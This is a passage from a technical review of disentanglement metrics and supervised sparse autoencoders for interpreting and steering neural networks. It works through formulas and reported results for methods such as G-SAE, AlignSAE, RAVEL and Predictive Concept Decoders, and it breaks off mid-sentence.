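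$$\frac{0.650 - 0.048}{0.650} \approx 0.93.$$

A perfect code doesn't reach 1 here, because the concepts exclude each other. Other kinds of dependence between concepts also lower the highest possible score. If toxic texts are mostly informal, a clean formality latent will carry information about toxicity. The score also depends heavily on the choice of label. If "which of the six concepts?" is treated as a single label with six values, each slot carries the same 0.650 bits about it, so the same perfect code has a MIG of 0.

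MIG doesn't penalise a latent for carrying several concepts. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that strong regularisation can gather all the factors in one latent, and that this makes MIG large. For continuous latents, the score depends on how one estimates the mutual information. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), for example, sorts each latent's values on 10,000 inputs into 20 bins.

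### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

These three scores, known together as DCI, separate two failures: a latent that serves several concepts, and a concept that needs several latents. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, give the formulas. First one trains a probe to predict the $K$ concepts from all $L$ latents. Let $R_{ij}$ be latent $i$'s share of the importance for predicting concept $j$, so that the shares for each concept add up to 1. For a linear probe, the shares can come from the absolute weights. Then

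$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_{i} R_{ij} \log_L R_{ij}.$$

Disentanglement $D$ is the average of the $D_i$, weighted by how much the probe uses each latent. Completeness $C$ is the plain average of the $C_j$. Informativeness $I$ is 1 minus the probe's average prediction loss. With a linear probe and as many latents as concepts, $D = C = I = 1$ means the latents match the concepts up to order and sign, once every variable has mean 0 and variance 1.

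The table shows scores for the toxicity and formality codes from earlier, and for one that represents both concepts in a single latent. Here $T$ and $F$ are independent fair coin flips, the latents are scaled to equal variance, and the probe is assumed to divide its weight evenly between identical latents.

| Code | MIG | $D$ | $C$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(T,\ F)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(T,\ T,\ F)$ | 0.50 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
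| $(T,\ T+F)$ | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 1 |
| $(T+F,\ T-F)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $(T+2F,\ 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, with a nonlinear probe |

Informativeness doesn't help find the axes, since a probe can undo the mixing in every row. The last row shows the problem with MIG, which only $D$ detects.

In the third row, the first latent detects only toxicity and the second mixes both concepts, yet $D_i$ is 0.13 for the first and 1 for the second. To predict formality, the probe has to subtract the toxicity latent from the mixed one, so it uses the toxicity latent for both concepts. A large probe weight may only cancel an unwanted contribution, as the entry $-0.75$ did in the read direction earlier.

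Spreading a concept over several latents also lowers completeness less in larger codes, because the logarithm has base $L$. A concept spread evenly over 10 of 10,000 latents still gets $C_j = 0.75$. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such scores, found that probe-based ones worked best when set up carefully, and recommended measuring each property separately.

### Scores for concept slots

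If training has assigned a slot to each concept, there is a simpler check. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, train an SAE with one slot for each type of question, such as "birth city" or "employer". They then make a table $C$ in which $C_{ij}$ is the share of questions of type $i$ for which slot $j$ has the largest value. Diagonal accuracy is the average share that lands in the right slot:

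$$\mathrm{Diag} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{i=1}^{R} C_{ii},$$

where $R$ is now the number of question types. Guessing gives $1/R$. The table covers only the slots, so any amount of leakage into the free latents leaves the score unchanged.

Diagonal accuracy also ignores how large the slot values are. In AlignSAE's simpler task, with six question types, diagonal accuracy reaches 1.00 but MIG is only 0.173, far below the ceiling of 0.93. This could happen if all the slots rise and fall together from one question to the next. The right slot can then always be the largest, even though its value alone is a weak indicator of the question type. The method's training loss doesn't discourage such shared shifts, because it compares the slots through a softmax, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every slot.

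Two further scores describe how concentrated a concept is. Let $B_{c,k}$ be the average value of latent $k$ on texts with concept $c$, divided by the sum of these averages over all the latents considered. Then

$$\mathrm{EffFeat}(c) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k} \ln B_{c,k}\Big), \qquad \mathrm{Top1C}(c) = \max_k B_{c,k}.$$

The effective number of features is 1 if a single latent has all the activity and $n$ if $n$ latents share it equally. Top-1 concentration is the largest latent's share of the activity.

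Both scores measure activity, not information about the concept. If one latent is 10 on every text and the concept's own slot is 1 when the concept is present, top-1 concentration is 0.91 and the effective number of features is 1.36. Both scores look excellent, but the dominant latent is the same whether or not the concept is present. The scores also depend on which latents are counted. Yang and colleagues define the average over the concept slots only, and six slots can't give an effective number above six. The hundreds or thousands that they report for a plain SAE must therefore come from a larger set of latents, and the comparison is fair only if AlignSAE's number also counts its free latents.

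### Predicting a concept from a few latents

A plain SAE has no slots, but $k$-sparse probing works on any code. The method is to pick the $k$ latents that best separate texts with and without a concept, train a probe on those alone, and report its accuracy on new texts. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used it on neurons. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, applies it to 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising a profession, a programming language or the sentiment of a review. It ranks latents by the difference between their average values on texts with and without the concept.

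With $k = 1$, the accuracy shows whether any single latent predicts the concept well, but not whether hundreds of others do too. Karvonen and colleagues also found that different SAEs score within a narrow range, which makes them hard to tell apart.

Average accuracy can also hide feature absorption, since a latent for "starts with S" might miss only 5% of the relevant tokens. SAEBench tests for absorption separately by training a probe for each first letter and finding the latents that best predict the letter. On tokens where those latents account for too little of the activation along the probe's direction, the test computes how much other latents contribute.

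The Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS) of Härle and colleagues combines single-latent accuracy with a test for leakage. It uses decision trees, which classify a text by comparing one latent at a time with a threshold. Let $a_0$ be the accuracy of the best single latent, and $a_p$ the accuracy of the best remaining one after removing the top $p$. Let $s_i$ be the accuracy of a tree that may use more and more latents as $i$ grows, up to a size $n$ at which it is nearly perfect. Then

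$$\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{local}}@p = 2\,(a_0 - a_p), \qquad \mathrm{FMS}_{\text{global}} = 1 - \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} (s_i - a_0),$$

$$\mathrm{FMS}@p = a_0 \times \frac{\mathrm{FMS}_{\text{local}}@p + \mathrm{FMS}_{\text{global}}}{2},$$

averaged over concepts. The local score is high if accuracy collapses without the best latent, and the global score is high if adding more latents hardly helps. The factor of 2 is there because guessing already gives an accuracy of 0.5.

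For a pretrained SAE on Llama 3, the best latent had an accuracy of 0.75 and the local score was 0.10. Accuracy without that latent was therefore 0.70, so the runner-up predicted the concept almost as well. The global score was 0.79, which means that the larger trees were 0.21 more accurate on average. Together,

$$0.75 \times \frac{0.10 + 0.79}{2} = 0.334.$$

Härle and colleagues give 0.34, presumably from unrounded inputs.

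This is worse than it looks, because a code with no information about the concept still gets an FMS of 0.25. For such a code, $a_0 = 0.5$ and the local score is 0, but the global score is 1 because extra latents don't help either. Despite its name, the score also doesn't test whether the latent has only one meaning. If a toxicity latent also fires on HTTP requests, that doesn't lower its score when the test texts contain no HTTP requests.

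### Why a trained slot does well on these scores

AlignSAE's training loss rewards making the correct slot the largest, and diagonal accuracy measures how often it is. A high score on the training questions therefore shows little more than that the optimisation worked. Much the same is true of $k$-sparse probing and the accuracy term in FMS when a slot was trained on the labels. In Härle and colleagues' own supervised SAE, the best latent for each of 26 concepts was the slot assigned to it, as intended. A plain SAE is trained without labels, so its lower scores are expected. A probe trained on the same labels is a fairer comparison.

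One could raise a plain SAE's single-latent accuracy to at least that of a good probe by adding a latent that holds the probe's output and has a decoder column of zeros. The reconstruction would stay exactly the same, and editing the new latent would have no effect on the model. MIG and the local part of FMS are harder to inflate this way, because they are lower when other latents still carry the concept.

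New wordings are a better test than new examples of the same wording, because a slot may have learned the word "born" rather than the concept "birth city". However, they still test only whether the concept can be read from the slot.

### Swap success

Yang and colleagues' test of intervention begins with a question such as "Where did Jesse Kian Tate go to college?" They add the decoder column $v_j$ of a different slot, say the one for "major", to the activation:

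$$h' = h + \alpha v_j .$$

The swap succeeds if the model now names this person's major. Swap success is the share of trials in which the answer matches exactly.

The success rate depends heavily on the strength $\alpha$. At the best layer, it was 0.54 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.85 at $\alpha = 2$ and 0.23 at $\alpha = 10$. Reporting the best strength for each method is reasonable, but it doesn't show how narrow the useful range can be. The exact-match rule is also strict. At $\alpha = 2$, about three quarters of the failed swaps still produced an answer of the right type, such as a wrong university when the target was a university. However, the test doesn't check what else the intervention changes.

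(The paper also describes a second procedure, which sets the original slot to 0 and the new one to $\alpha$, then replaces the whole activation with the decoder's output. That is a different intervention, because it also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.)

### Cause and Isolation

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests directly for side effects. Its dataset contains entities with several attributes, such as cities with a country, a continent and a language. To test a claim that certain latents encode the continent, one runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and records those latents at the token for Tokyo. One then runs it on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the same latents at Paris with the recorded values. If the claim is right, the model should answer "Asia", but with the same replacement it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

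Let $A_E$ be the value of attribute $A$ for the original entity $E$, and $A_{E'}$ its value for the other entity. Then

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr(\text{output} = A_{E'}), \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{A^* \neq A} \Pr(\text{output} = A^*_E),$$

where $m$ is the number of attributes, and Cause uses prompts about $A$ while Isolation uses prompts about each other attribute $A^*$. The overall score, Disentangle, is the average of Cause and Isolation. Intervening on more dimensions generally raises Cause and lowers Isolation.

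The average can mislead, so it helps to look at the Cause and Isolation scores separately. An intervention that does nothing has a Cause near 0 and an Isolation near 1, which average to about 0.5, while replacing the entire activation scored only about 0.40 on Llama 2 7B. Huang and colleagues also point out that a perfect score may be impossible if the model itself doesn't keep two attributes apart. None of their supervised methods could fully separate a city's country from its language.

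SAEBench's version uses cities and Nobel laureates, with three attributes each. It trains a mask that selects which latents to transfer, using 7,000 examples, half for Cause and half for Isolation, and tests it on another 3,000. Because the mask can select any number of latents, a good score is evidence that the code is disentangled, but it doesn't show that it is axis-aligned. As an upper reference point, Karvonen and colleagues trained directions on the intervention task itself, without an SAE, and got a score of 0.87.

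The SAE's reconstruction error also affects this test. In some of their other tests, Karvonen and colleagues add the error back after editing the latents, so that only the edit changes the activation. In RAVEL they leave it out, because adding it back often lowered the score by about 0.02. Both the edit and the reconstruction error therefore change the activation.

### When reading and intervention disagree

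A latent's read direction can be good while its write direction is bad, or the reverse. AlignSAE has examples of both. Without the penalty that separates slots from free latents, diagonal accuracy on new wordings was 0.689 but swap success was only 0.046. Without the loss that makes slots predict answers, diagonal accuracy was close to chance at 0.172, but swap success was 0.72 at a very large $\alpha$ of 100.

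Even with two good vectors, an edit may fail if the model can get the concept from somewhere else. On questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", AlignSAE's diagonal accuracy was 100%, but its swap success was 7.86%. Yang and colleagues say this is because the edit changes one token's activation at one layer, while the answer also depends on attention to earlier tokens. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by editing several positions at once.

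Successful steering doesn't prove that a concept has one latent, either. Karvonen and colleagues note that pushing a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even when many others carry the same concept. Setting latents to zero is a stricter test, because the concept disappears only if all the latents that carry it have been found. Two SAEBench tests do this. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one class of texts and checks whether a probe for that class gets worse while probes for other classes don't. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a probe that has learned to use gender when predicting profession, and checks whether removing the gender latents makes it predict profession better. Both tests measure the effect on probes, not on the model's output. Their main results come from removing 20 latents at a time, so a good score doesn't mean one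 latent would have been enough.

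## How does a prediction loss tie a concept to a chosen latent?

A prediction loss that compares one latent with a label depends on the choice of axes, unlike the reconstruction loss. If two latents hold $c_1 + c_2$ and $c_1 - c_2$, a decoder can still recover the activation, but neither latent will match the labels for the first concept. Härle and colleagues use such a loss in the guided sparse autoencoder (G-SAE), which they introduced together with the Feature Monosemanticity Score (FMS). G-SAE reserves one latent for each labelled concept and trains that latent to output the label.

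### The guided sparse autoencoder

G-SAE is a TopK SAE with a sigmoid after the TopK step:

$$a = W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(\mathrm{TopK}(a)), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Taken literally, this formula gives a value of 0.5 to every latent that TopK sets to zero, because $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, and the code would not be sparse. Härle and colleagues describe the latents as sparse, with 0 for a concept's absence and 1 for its full presence, so the dropped latents presumably end up at 0.

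The training loss has two terms with equal weight. With $n$ slots and labels $y_i$,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \hat h - h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2} \;-\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big( y_i \ln z_i + (1 - y_i) \ln (1 - z_i) \big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss divided by the squared length of the activation. It is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a decoder that always returns the zero vector. The second term is binary cross-entropy. It is near 0 if every slot is close to its label and 0.69 if every slot is at 0.5. Dividing by the squared length keeps the two terms on similar scales, so neither dominates.

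Training works on single tokens, but many datasets label only whole texts. For these datasets, Härle and colleagues copy the text's label to all its tokens, so every "the" in a toxic text is labeled toxic. They expect such errors to average out over many tokens. But cross-entropy is lowest when the slot equals the share of positive labels among tokens with the same activation. If "the" is equally common in toxic and harmless texts, and its activation contains nothing about the context, the best value for the slot is 0.5 rather than 0.

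Because of attention, a token's activations usually contain some information about its context, so the slot can learn to estimate whether the token belongs to a toxic text rather than whether the token itself is toxic. This is consistent with examples in the paper, where the toxicity slot is active throughout toxic sentences, including on harmless words, while the next-best latent responds mainly to swear words.

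### One gradient step

Suppose the toxicity slot has the value 0.6 on a token with label 1, and there are no other slots. The label loss is $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$. For a sigmoid followed by cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the value before the sigmoid is simply the slot's value minus the label:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}}{\partial a} = z - y = 0.6 - 1 = -0.4 .$$

Since $a = w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ is the slot's encoder row, the gradient with respect to $w$ is $-0.4\,h$. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the row to

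$$w + 0.4\,\eta\, h ,$$

so the row moves toward this activation. Take the activation $h = (2.6,\ 0.8)$ from the two-concept example and $\eta = 0.1$. The row changes by $(0.104,\ 0.032)$ and the bias by 0.04, which together raise $a$ from 0.41 to 0.74. The slot's value on the same token is now 0.68, and the loss has dropped to 0.39.

The row moves toward the whole activation, including parts unrelated to toxicity. Tokens with label 0 correct for this. If the slot is at 0.6 on such a token, the loss is 0.92, the gradient is $+0.6$, and the row moves away from the activation. At the start of training, with equal numbers of both labels and the slot near 0.5 everywhere, the average step is $\tfrac14 \eta\,(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, so the row initially moves in the direction of the difference in means.

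After that, the tokens with the largest errors have the most influence on the row. If the two concepts in the example are independent, the difference in means points along $d_1 = (1,\ 0)$, and a row pointing that way also responds to the second concept. Texts with a lot of the second concept then get values that are too high, and their errors move the row away from $d_2$ and toward $(1,\ -0.75)$, the correct read direction. With the label loss alone, a slot is a logistic-regression probe.

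TopK makes one difference. It passes no gradient to the latents it drops, so as the equations stand, a slot that ought to be active but isn't among the $k$ largest gets no correction on that token. (With several slots, the average over $n$ also divides each slot's gradient by $n$.)

### How the decoder column learns

The label loss trains only the encoder. The decoder's weights come into play after the latents already have their values, so changing these weights can't change how well a slot predicts its label. The slot's decoder column $v$ learns only from reconstruction, whose gradient changes it to

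$$v + 2\eta\, z\, \frac{h - \hat h}{\lVert h \rVert^2} .$$

The column moves toward the part of the activation that the autoencoder has not yet copied, and it moves further when the slot is more active. Suppose a free latent already contributes $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ to the copy of $(2.6,\ 0.8)$ and the slot's column is still zero. The missing part is $(2,\ 0)$, so the column moves along $d_1$, which is the correct write direction. If the free latents had copied the whole activation, nothing would be missing and the column would not move.

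Even a perfect copy doesn't guarantee the right column. In a linear code, let the slot hold exactly $c_1$ and a free latent hold $c_1 + c_2$. Because

$$c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 = c_1 (d_1 - d_2) + (c_1 + c_2)\, d_2 ,$$

the decoder can copy every activation perfectly with $d_1 - d_2 = (0.4,\ -0.8)$ as the slot's column. The slot is as good a detector as before, but adding its column to an activation raises the first concept and lowers the second by the same amount. AlignSAE has extra loss terms against leakage of this kind, whereas G-SAE relies on reconstruction and sparsity.

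The reconstruction loss also acts on the encoder row, since the slot's value affects the reconstructed activation. The row is therefore a compromise between predicting the label and helping to reconstruct the activation.

To detect a concept, one runs only the encoder and looks at the slot. To steer, one adds the decoder columns to the activation, with three factors for each:

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_{i} \beta_i \gamma_i v_i, \qquad \beta_i = \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert} .$$

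The factor $\beta_i$ scales each column to the length of the activation, so $\alpha = 1$ is a very strong intervention, and useful values lie between $-1$ and 1. For a single concept, $\gamma_i = 1$. For several concepts at once, $\gamma_i$ is $z_i$ for each concept to be reduced and $1 - z_i$ for each concept to be increased. Steering away from personal information is therefore weaker for a text that already contains little of it. Neither detection nor steering uses the reconstructed activation, so reconstruction errors don't enter the model.

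### Results on Llama 3 8B

Härle and colleagues trained G-SAEs on activations from Llama 3 8B, an open language model by Meta, taken after its third or eleventh block. Each autoencoder had 24,576 latents, six times the number of activation dimensions, and TopK kept 2,048 of them active, which is a lot for an SAE.

The experiments used three datasets. The first, RealToxicityPrompts, contains texts with toxicity scores, which were converted to yes-or-no labels with a cutoff of 0.5. The second pairs lines by Shakespeare with modern versions. The third labels individual words with 24 kinds of personal information, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. The plain SAE in the main comparison used the same data without the label loss.

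The average FMS@1 was 0.52 for G-SAE and 0.27 for the plain SAE. Härle and colleagues call this nearly double, but the ratio means little because a code with no information about the concept scores 0.25. The components of the score are easier to interpret. The best single latent had an accuracy of 0.86 in G-SAE and 0.70 in the plain SAE. A decision tree on the plain SAE's latents needed 41 nodes on average to match a slot, and more than 750 for IP addresses, usernames and phone numbers. Slot values also separated texts with and without a concept better than the plain SAE's latents did, with AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.59 when converted from the paper's rank correlations.

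The local part of FMS also shows how good the second-best latent is. In the G-SAEs, that latent had an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.72 on all three datasets, compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for the best latent of the plain SAE. So guidance gave each concept one much better latent, but the remaining latents predicted the concept about as well as those of the plain SAE.

On the username "20jey.malov", the plain SAE's latents for usernames and email addresses either both fire or both stay inactive, whereas in the G-SAE only the username slot fires. Closely related slots, such as those for first and last names, still respond weakly to each other's concepts, but no slot responds to unlabeled words.

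Toxicity improved least, from 0.26 to 0.37. Härle and colleagues suspect it is too broad for one latent and suggest splitting it into concepts such as hate speech and profanity. In support of this, removing the five best latents reduces accuracy about twice as much as removing the best one. The copied labels may also be part of the reason, because a single insult can make a long text toxic, whereas many words in a Shakespearean sentence show its style.

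The label loss can also be a later addition to a finished SAE. Härle and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE from the research group EleutherAI, which had seen 8.5 billion tokens in its original training, on a few million more. A table in the paper presents the results as guidance during pretraining versus guidance during fine-tuning. However, the appendix gives exactly the same "pretraining" numbers for the EleutherAI SAE without any guidance, so that table is really a comparison of before and after. Here are the FMS@1 scores for all four versions:

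| Concept | Plain SAE, small datasets | G-SAE from scratch, small datasets | Pretrained SAE | Pretrained SAE, fine-tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Shakespearean style | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Personal information | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Fine-tuning with labels helped on all three datasets. But for toxicity, the large pretrained SAE had a better score without any labels than the G-SAE trained from scratch. For the other two, training from scratch gave much higher scores than fine-tuning. (The SAEs also differ in size and training data, so this isn't a clean test of when to add the labels.)

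Training from scratch also produced worse reconstructions, a drawback FMS doesn't measure. SAEBench scores how well the language model still predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations, with 1 meaning it predicts as well as before. The pretrained SAE scored 0.99. The three G-SAEs trained from scratch scored between 0.69 and 0.81, though their plain counterparts were no better, with 0.57 to 0.81. After fine-tuning, the score was still 0.98 for toxicity and Shakespeare but only 0.90 for personal information.

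Härle and colleagues conclude that guidance doesn't harm an SAE's general abilities. Most of their numbers support this, but on the personal-information data, reconstruction error rose from 0.131 to 0.264 and the absorption fraction rose from 0.06 to 0.41. They count the rise in absorption as an improvement, although a larger fraction normally means that other latents have taken over more of a concept.

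For steering, the main measure is a "success rate" that averages two judgements of the model's output, one by a classifier for the concept and one by a language model that rates grammar and coherence. Härle and colleagues report these rates for reducing toxicity, imitating Shakespeare, doing both at once, and avoiding personal information:

| Method | Toxicity | Shakespeare | Both | Personal information |
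|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Difference in means | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Plain SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

Three other methods never did better than the difference in means. G-SAE performed almost the same as that baseline on toxicity and the same on the combined task, but it was clearly better on Shakespearean style and personal information. A language model that compared outputs in pairs also chose G-SAE's more often. The paper attributes the advantage to $\gamma$, which adapts the strength to each text. That can't explain the toxicity or Shakespeare results, since $\gamma$ is always 1 for a single concept. A better decoder column might explain them, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

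Härle and colleagues note that their method needs labels before training, which becomes impractical for a large number of concepts. They also report that a higher weight on the label loss made the slots easier to interpret but slightly worsened reconstruction. They suggest adding a loss that reduces correlations between latents, but haven't tested it.

### Adding named latents to a finished autoencoder

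*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) presents CB-SAE, a method that deletes the weakest latents from an ordinary SAE and adds slots for concepts the SAE lacks. The method applies to CLIP, a model that matches images with text and processes images for several larger models.

They first gave each of the 65,536 latents in an SAE two scores. The interpretability score measures how well the latent's activity across images matches the best-fitting name from a list of concepts. For the steerability score, they showed a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and set the latent to a high value. They then checked whether LLaVA's one-word description was close in meaning to the latent's name. Only 19% of latents were above average on both scores. The SAE also lacked 27–45% of the concepts in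 two lists based on ImageNet, the image collection they had trained it on.

CB-SAE keeps the best 30,000 latents, freezes them, and trains new slots for the missing concepts. The labels come from a second CLIP model, which estimates how well each image matches each concept's name, so no hand labeling is needed. The reconstruction loss trains both the encoder and the decoder of the slots. The label loss trains only the encoder, as in G-SAE. A third loss trains only the decoder, by passing the reconstructed activation through the encoder again and comparing the resulting slot values with the labels.

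This gives the decoder columns a signal from the labels, which they don't get in G-SAE. But the third loss can help only where the copy is imperfect, because a perfect copy produces the same slot values on the second pass as on the first, no matter how strange the individual columns are. The third loss raised steerability by 2.9%.

Across three image models, CB-SAE's average interpretability was 32.1% higher than the original SAE's, and its steerability was 14.5% higher. Much of this comes from deleting the latents with low scores, which raises an average automatically. The breakdown for one LLaVA model shows it:

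| Latents | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, all | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Original SAE, deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Original SAE, kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New slots | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| CB-SAE, all | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The new slots are the easiest to interpret but steer less well than the latents that survived the selection. The interpretability score is also somewhat biased in their favour, because it comes from a CLIP model, as did their training labels. Kulkarni and colleagues used a larger CLIP model for the evaluation to reduce this bias.

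CASL leaves all the latents as they are and uses supervision to find out which ones matter for a concept. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, work with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They train an SAE with 65,536 latents on a frozen model's activations and then freeze the SAE too. For each concept, they learn a linear map from the code to a change in the activation,

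$$\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta .$$

The loss uses CLIP to measure how well the edited image fits a description such as "smiling", and it penalises other changes to the image. CASL uses 1,000 images per concept and assigns the latents with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ to the concept. To edit an image with one latent, it uses that latent's column of $W_\Delta$ instead of its column in the SAE's decoder. A successful edit therefore shows that the new column works but provides little evidence about the write direction that the SAE had learned.

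He and colleagues measure side effects by dividing the classifier-measured change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. With one latent, CASL had the highest ratio for all five facial attributes tested. For smiling, its ratio was 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five other editing methods. Its lead on the other four attributes was between 0.03 and 0.13, which is small given standard deviations of about 1 across images and only 32 images per attribute. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the edit is large enough to be useful.

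The selected latents are far from detecting one concept each. A classifier recognised smiling with 67% accuracy using only the top latent, and 99% using the top 16. Across the five attributes, accuracy was 66–76% with one latent and 82–99% with 16. When editing smiling, however, using more latents caused more side effects for the same change in the target.

In a related approach for language models, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses labelled datasets to name the latents of an ordinary SAE, whereas earlier work asked a language model to describe them. Latents chosen with the labelled data steered much better than AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, had suggested, but not quite as well as asking for the concept in the prompt.

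### Labels as a preset code

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026), the labels determine the code directly. Each concept gets a block of ten latents. If an input lacks the concept, the block is zero. Otherwise, it contains ten trainable values, which are the same for every input with that concept. Training adjusts these values and a linear decoder to reconstruct the activations, without an encoder.

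This is simpler than it looks. A block with fixed values always adds the same vector to the reconstruction, so the method represents an activation as

$$h \approx \sum_{k \in S} v_k ,$$

where $S$ is the set of concepts in the input and $v_k$ is the contribution of concept $k$. This is in effect a linear regression of activations on labels. One latent per concept would do just as well as ten, and larger blocks, which El Harzli and colleagues suggest as a way to get finer control, would not let the decoder-only version represent anything new.

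The method is close to the reverse of G-SAE, because the labels determine the write directions and there are no read directions. Unlike a difference in means, regression can separate correlated concepts, as long as it has labels for both and their combinations vary enough. For example, if blond characters in the training prompts hold a gun more often than others do, the mean difference for "blond" includes part of the direction for "gun".

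El Harzli and colleagues tested this on prompt embeddings, the vectors through which a written prompt controls the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They trained on about 1,500 prompts that varied in hair colour, eye colour, setting and objects, leaving out certain combinations. They then replaced "brown hair" with "blond hair" in settings where the training prompts had no blond character with blue eyes. The hair colour changed correctly in all of the more than 50 images they looked at.

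That is encouraging, but the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image, and the paper acknowledges that hair colour may be an easy case. It gives no numerical comparison with other editing methods. Without an encoder, the method also can't detect a concept in a new activation. The paper describes a version with an encoder, but that version multiplies the code by a mask of the labels, so using it still requires knowing which concepts an input contains.

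*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds named concepts into the language model itself. It splits the model's final hidden state into contributions from known concepts and unknown concepts, plus a remainder. The last layer receives a sum of concept contributions, so each output score is a linear function of the concepts' values. The predictions have to pass through these values, whereas an SAE trained afterwards can have a latent that the model ignores. One can also calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to an output.

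### Predicting behaviour instead of labels

The prediction target can also be the network's own behaviour, which requires no human labels. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains an SAE on the activations of a game-playing agent and adds a linear layer that uses the sparse code to predict the agent's scores for its possible actions. This encourages the latents to keep information relevant to the agent's decisions.

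Predicting behaviour doesn't tie a concept to a chosen latent, though, because the extra trainable layer can undo any invertible mixing of the latents, just as a linear decoder can. G-SAE's label loss prevents such mixing for the slots because there is no trainable layer between a slot and its label. When the target is behaviour, the axes still have to be set by sparsity, and someone has to work out afterwards what each latent means.

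Predictive Concept Decoders (PCDs) drop reconstruction altogether. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, at the research organisation Transluce, train an encoder to pass on the information that helps a second language model predict what comes next. They take passages of web text and split each into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model under study, reads the prefix and the middle. The encoder turns its activation at each middle token into a code with 32,768 latents, of which 16 are active. The decoder, a copy of the same language model with a small number of trainable weights, receives these codes and has to predict the suffix:

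$$\mathcal{L} = - \sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1},\ z_1, \dots, z_{16}\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the $t$-th token of the suffix and $z_1, \dots, z_{16}$ are the codes of the middle tokens. The decoder never sees the prefix, the middle or the original activations. The target is the text that really follows. Huang and colleagues also tried to match the studied model's own predictions, which worked slightly less well.

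Many latents became inactive during training, including nearly a third in a run with 72 million tokens. An additional loss therefore moves the encoder rows of inactive latents toward current activations, which kept over 90% of latents in use. Afterwards, a separate system describes each latent based on the texts that activate it most.

Huang and colleagues compared PCDs with SAEs trained on the same text, measuring how well the descriptions predict when a latent fires and whether any single latent can identify attributes of a user such as marital status. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, PCDs did better than SAEs with either 16 or 50 active latents. With more data, SAEs with 50 active latents did better, because the PCDs stopped improving at around 100 million tokens. Allowing more active latents didn't help the PCDs in preliminary tests. These are small amounts of data for an SAE.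 The pretrained SAE that Härle and colleagues fine-tuned had been trained on 8.5 billion tokens, so the range in which PCDs did better is probably not the one that matters most in practice.

To find the reason for the plateau, Huang and colleagues trained SAEs with an intermediate objective. These SAEs still reconstruct activations, but their loss measures how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction replaces the original. They also stopped improving, and with more data they got worse at identifying user attributes. So the plateau seems to come from training on predictions, not from the separate decoder. Huang and colleagues suggest that this objective may be too easy and provide too little training signal for the latents.

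In another test, they added a vector for one of 58 known concepts to the model's activations and looked at the 16 latents whose encoder rows matched the vector best. Both methods reliably found at least one related latent, but the SAE found more that were directly relevant. They conclude that an ordinary SAE may still be the best dictionary for studying a model's activations.

The encoder trained with the prediction objective gave the decoder more useful information than an SAE encoder did. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user, then tested it on gender and age, which they had left out of the fine-tuning data. With the PCD's encoder, the decoder did about as well as a similar decoder that reads the full activations, but it did poorly with a frozen SAE encoder.

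But useful latents are not always the ones a person would have asked for. In one example, the model had been told that the user was a woman, and the relevant latents included one for words such as "she" and "girl". In another, the user was a man, and the relevant latents were for the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

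## What keeps the concept out of the other latents?

A loss that makes a slot predict its label does not stop the free latents from carrying the same concept, and G-SAE has no term against this. Suppose a concept has the value $c$ and the write direction $d$, and that the slot and one free latent both hold exactly $c$. Together they contribute

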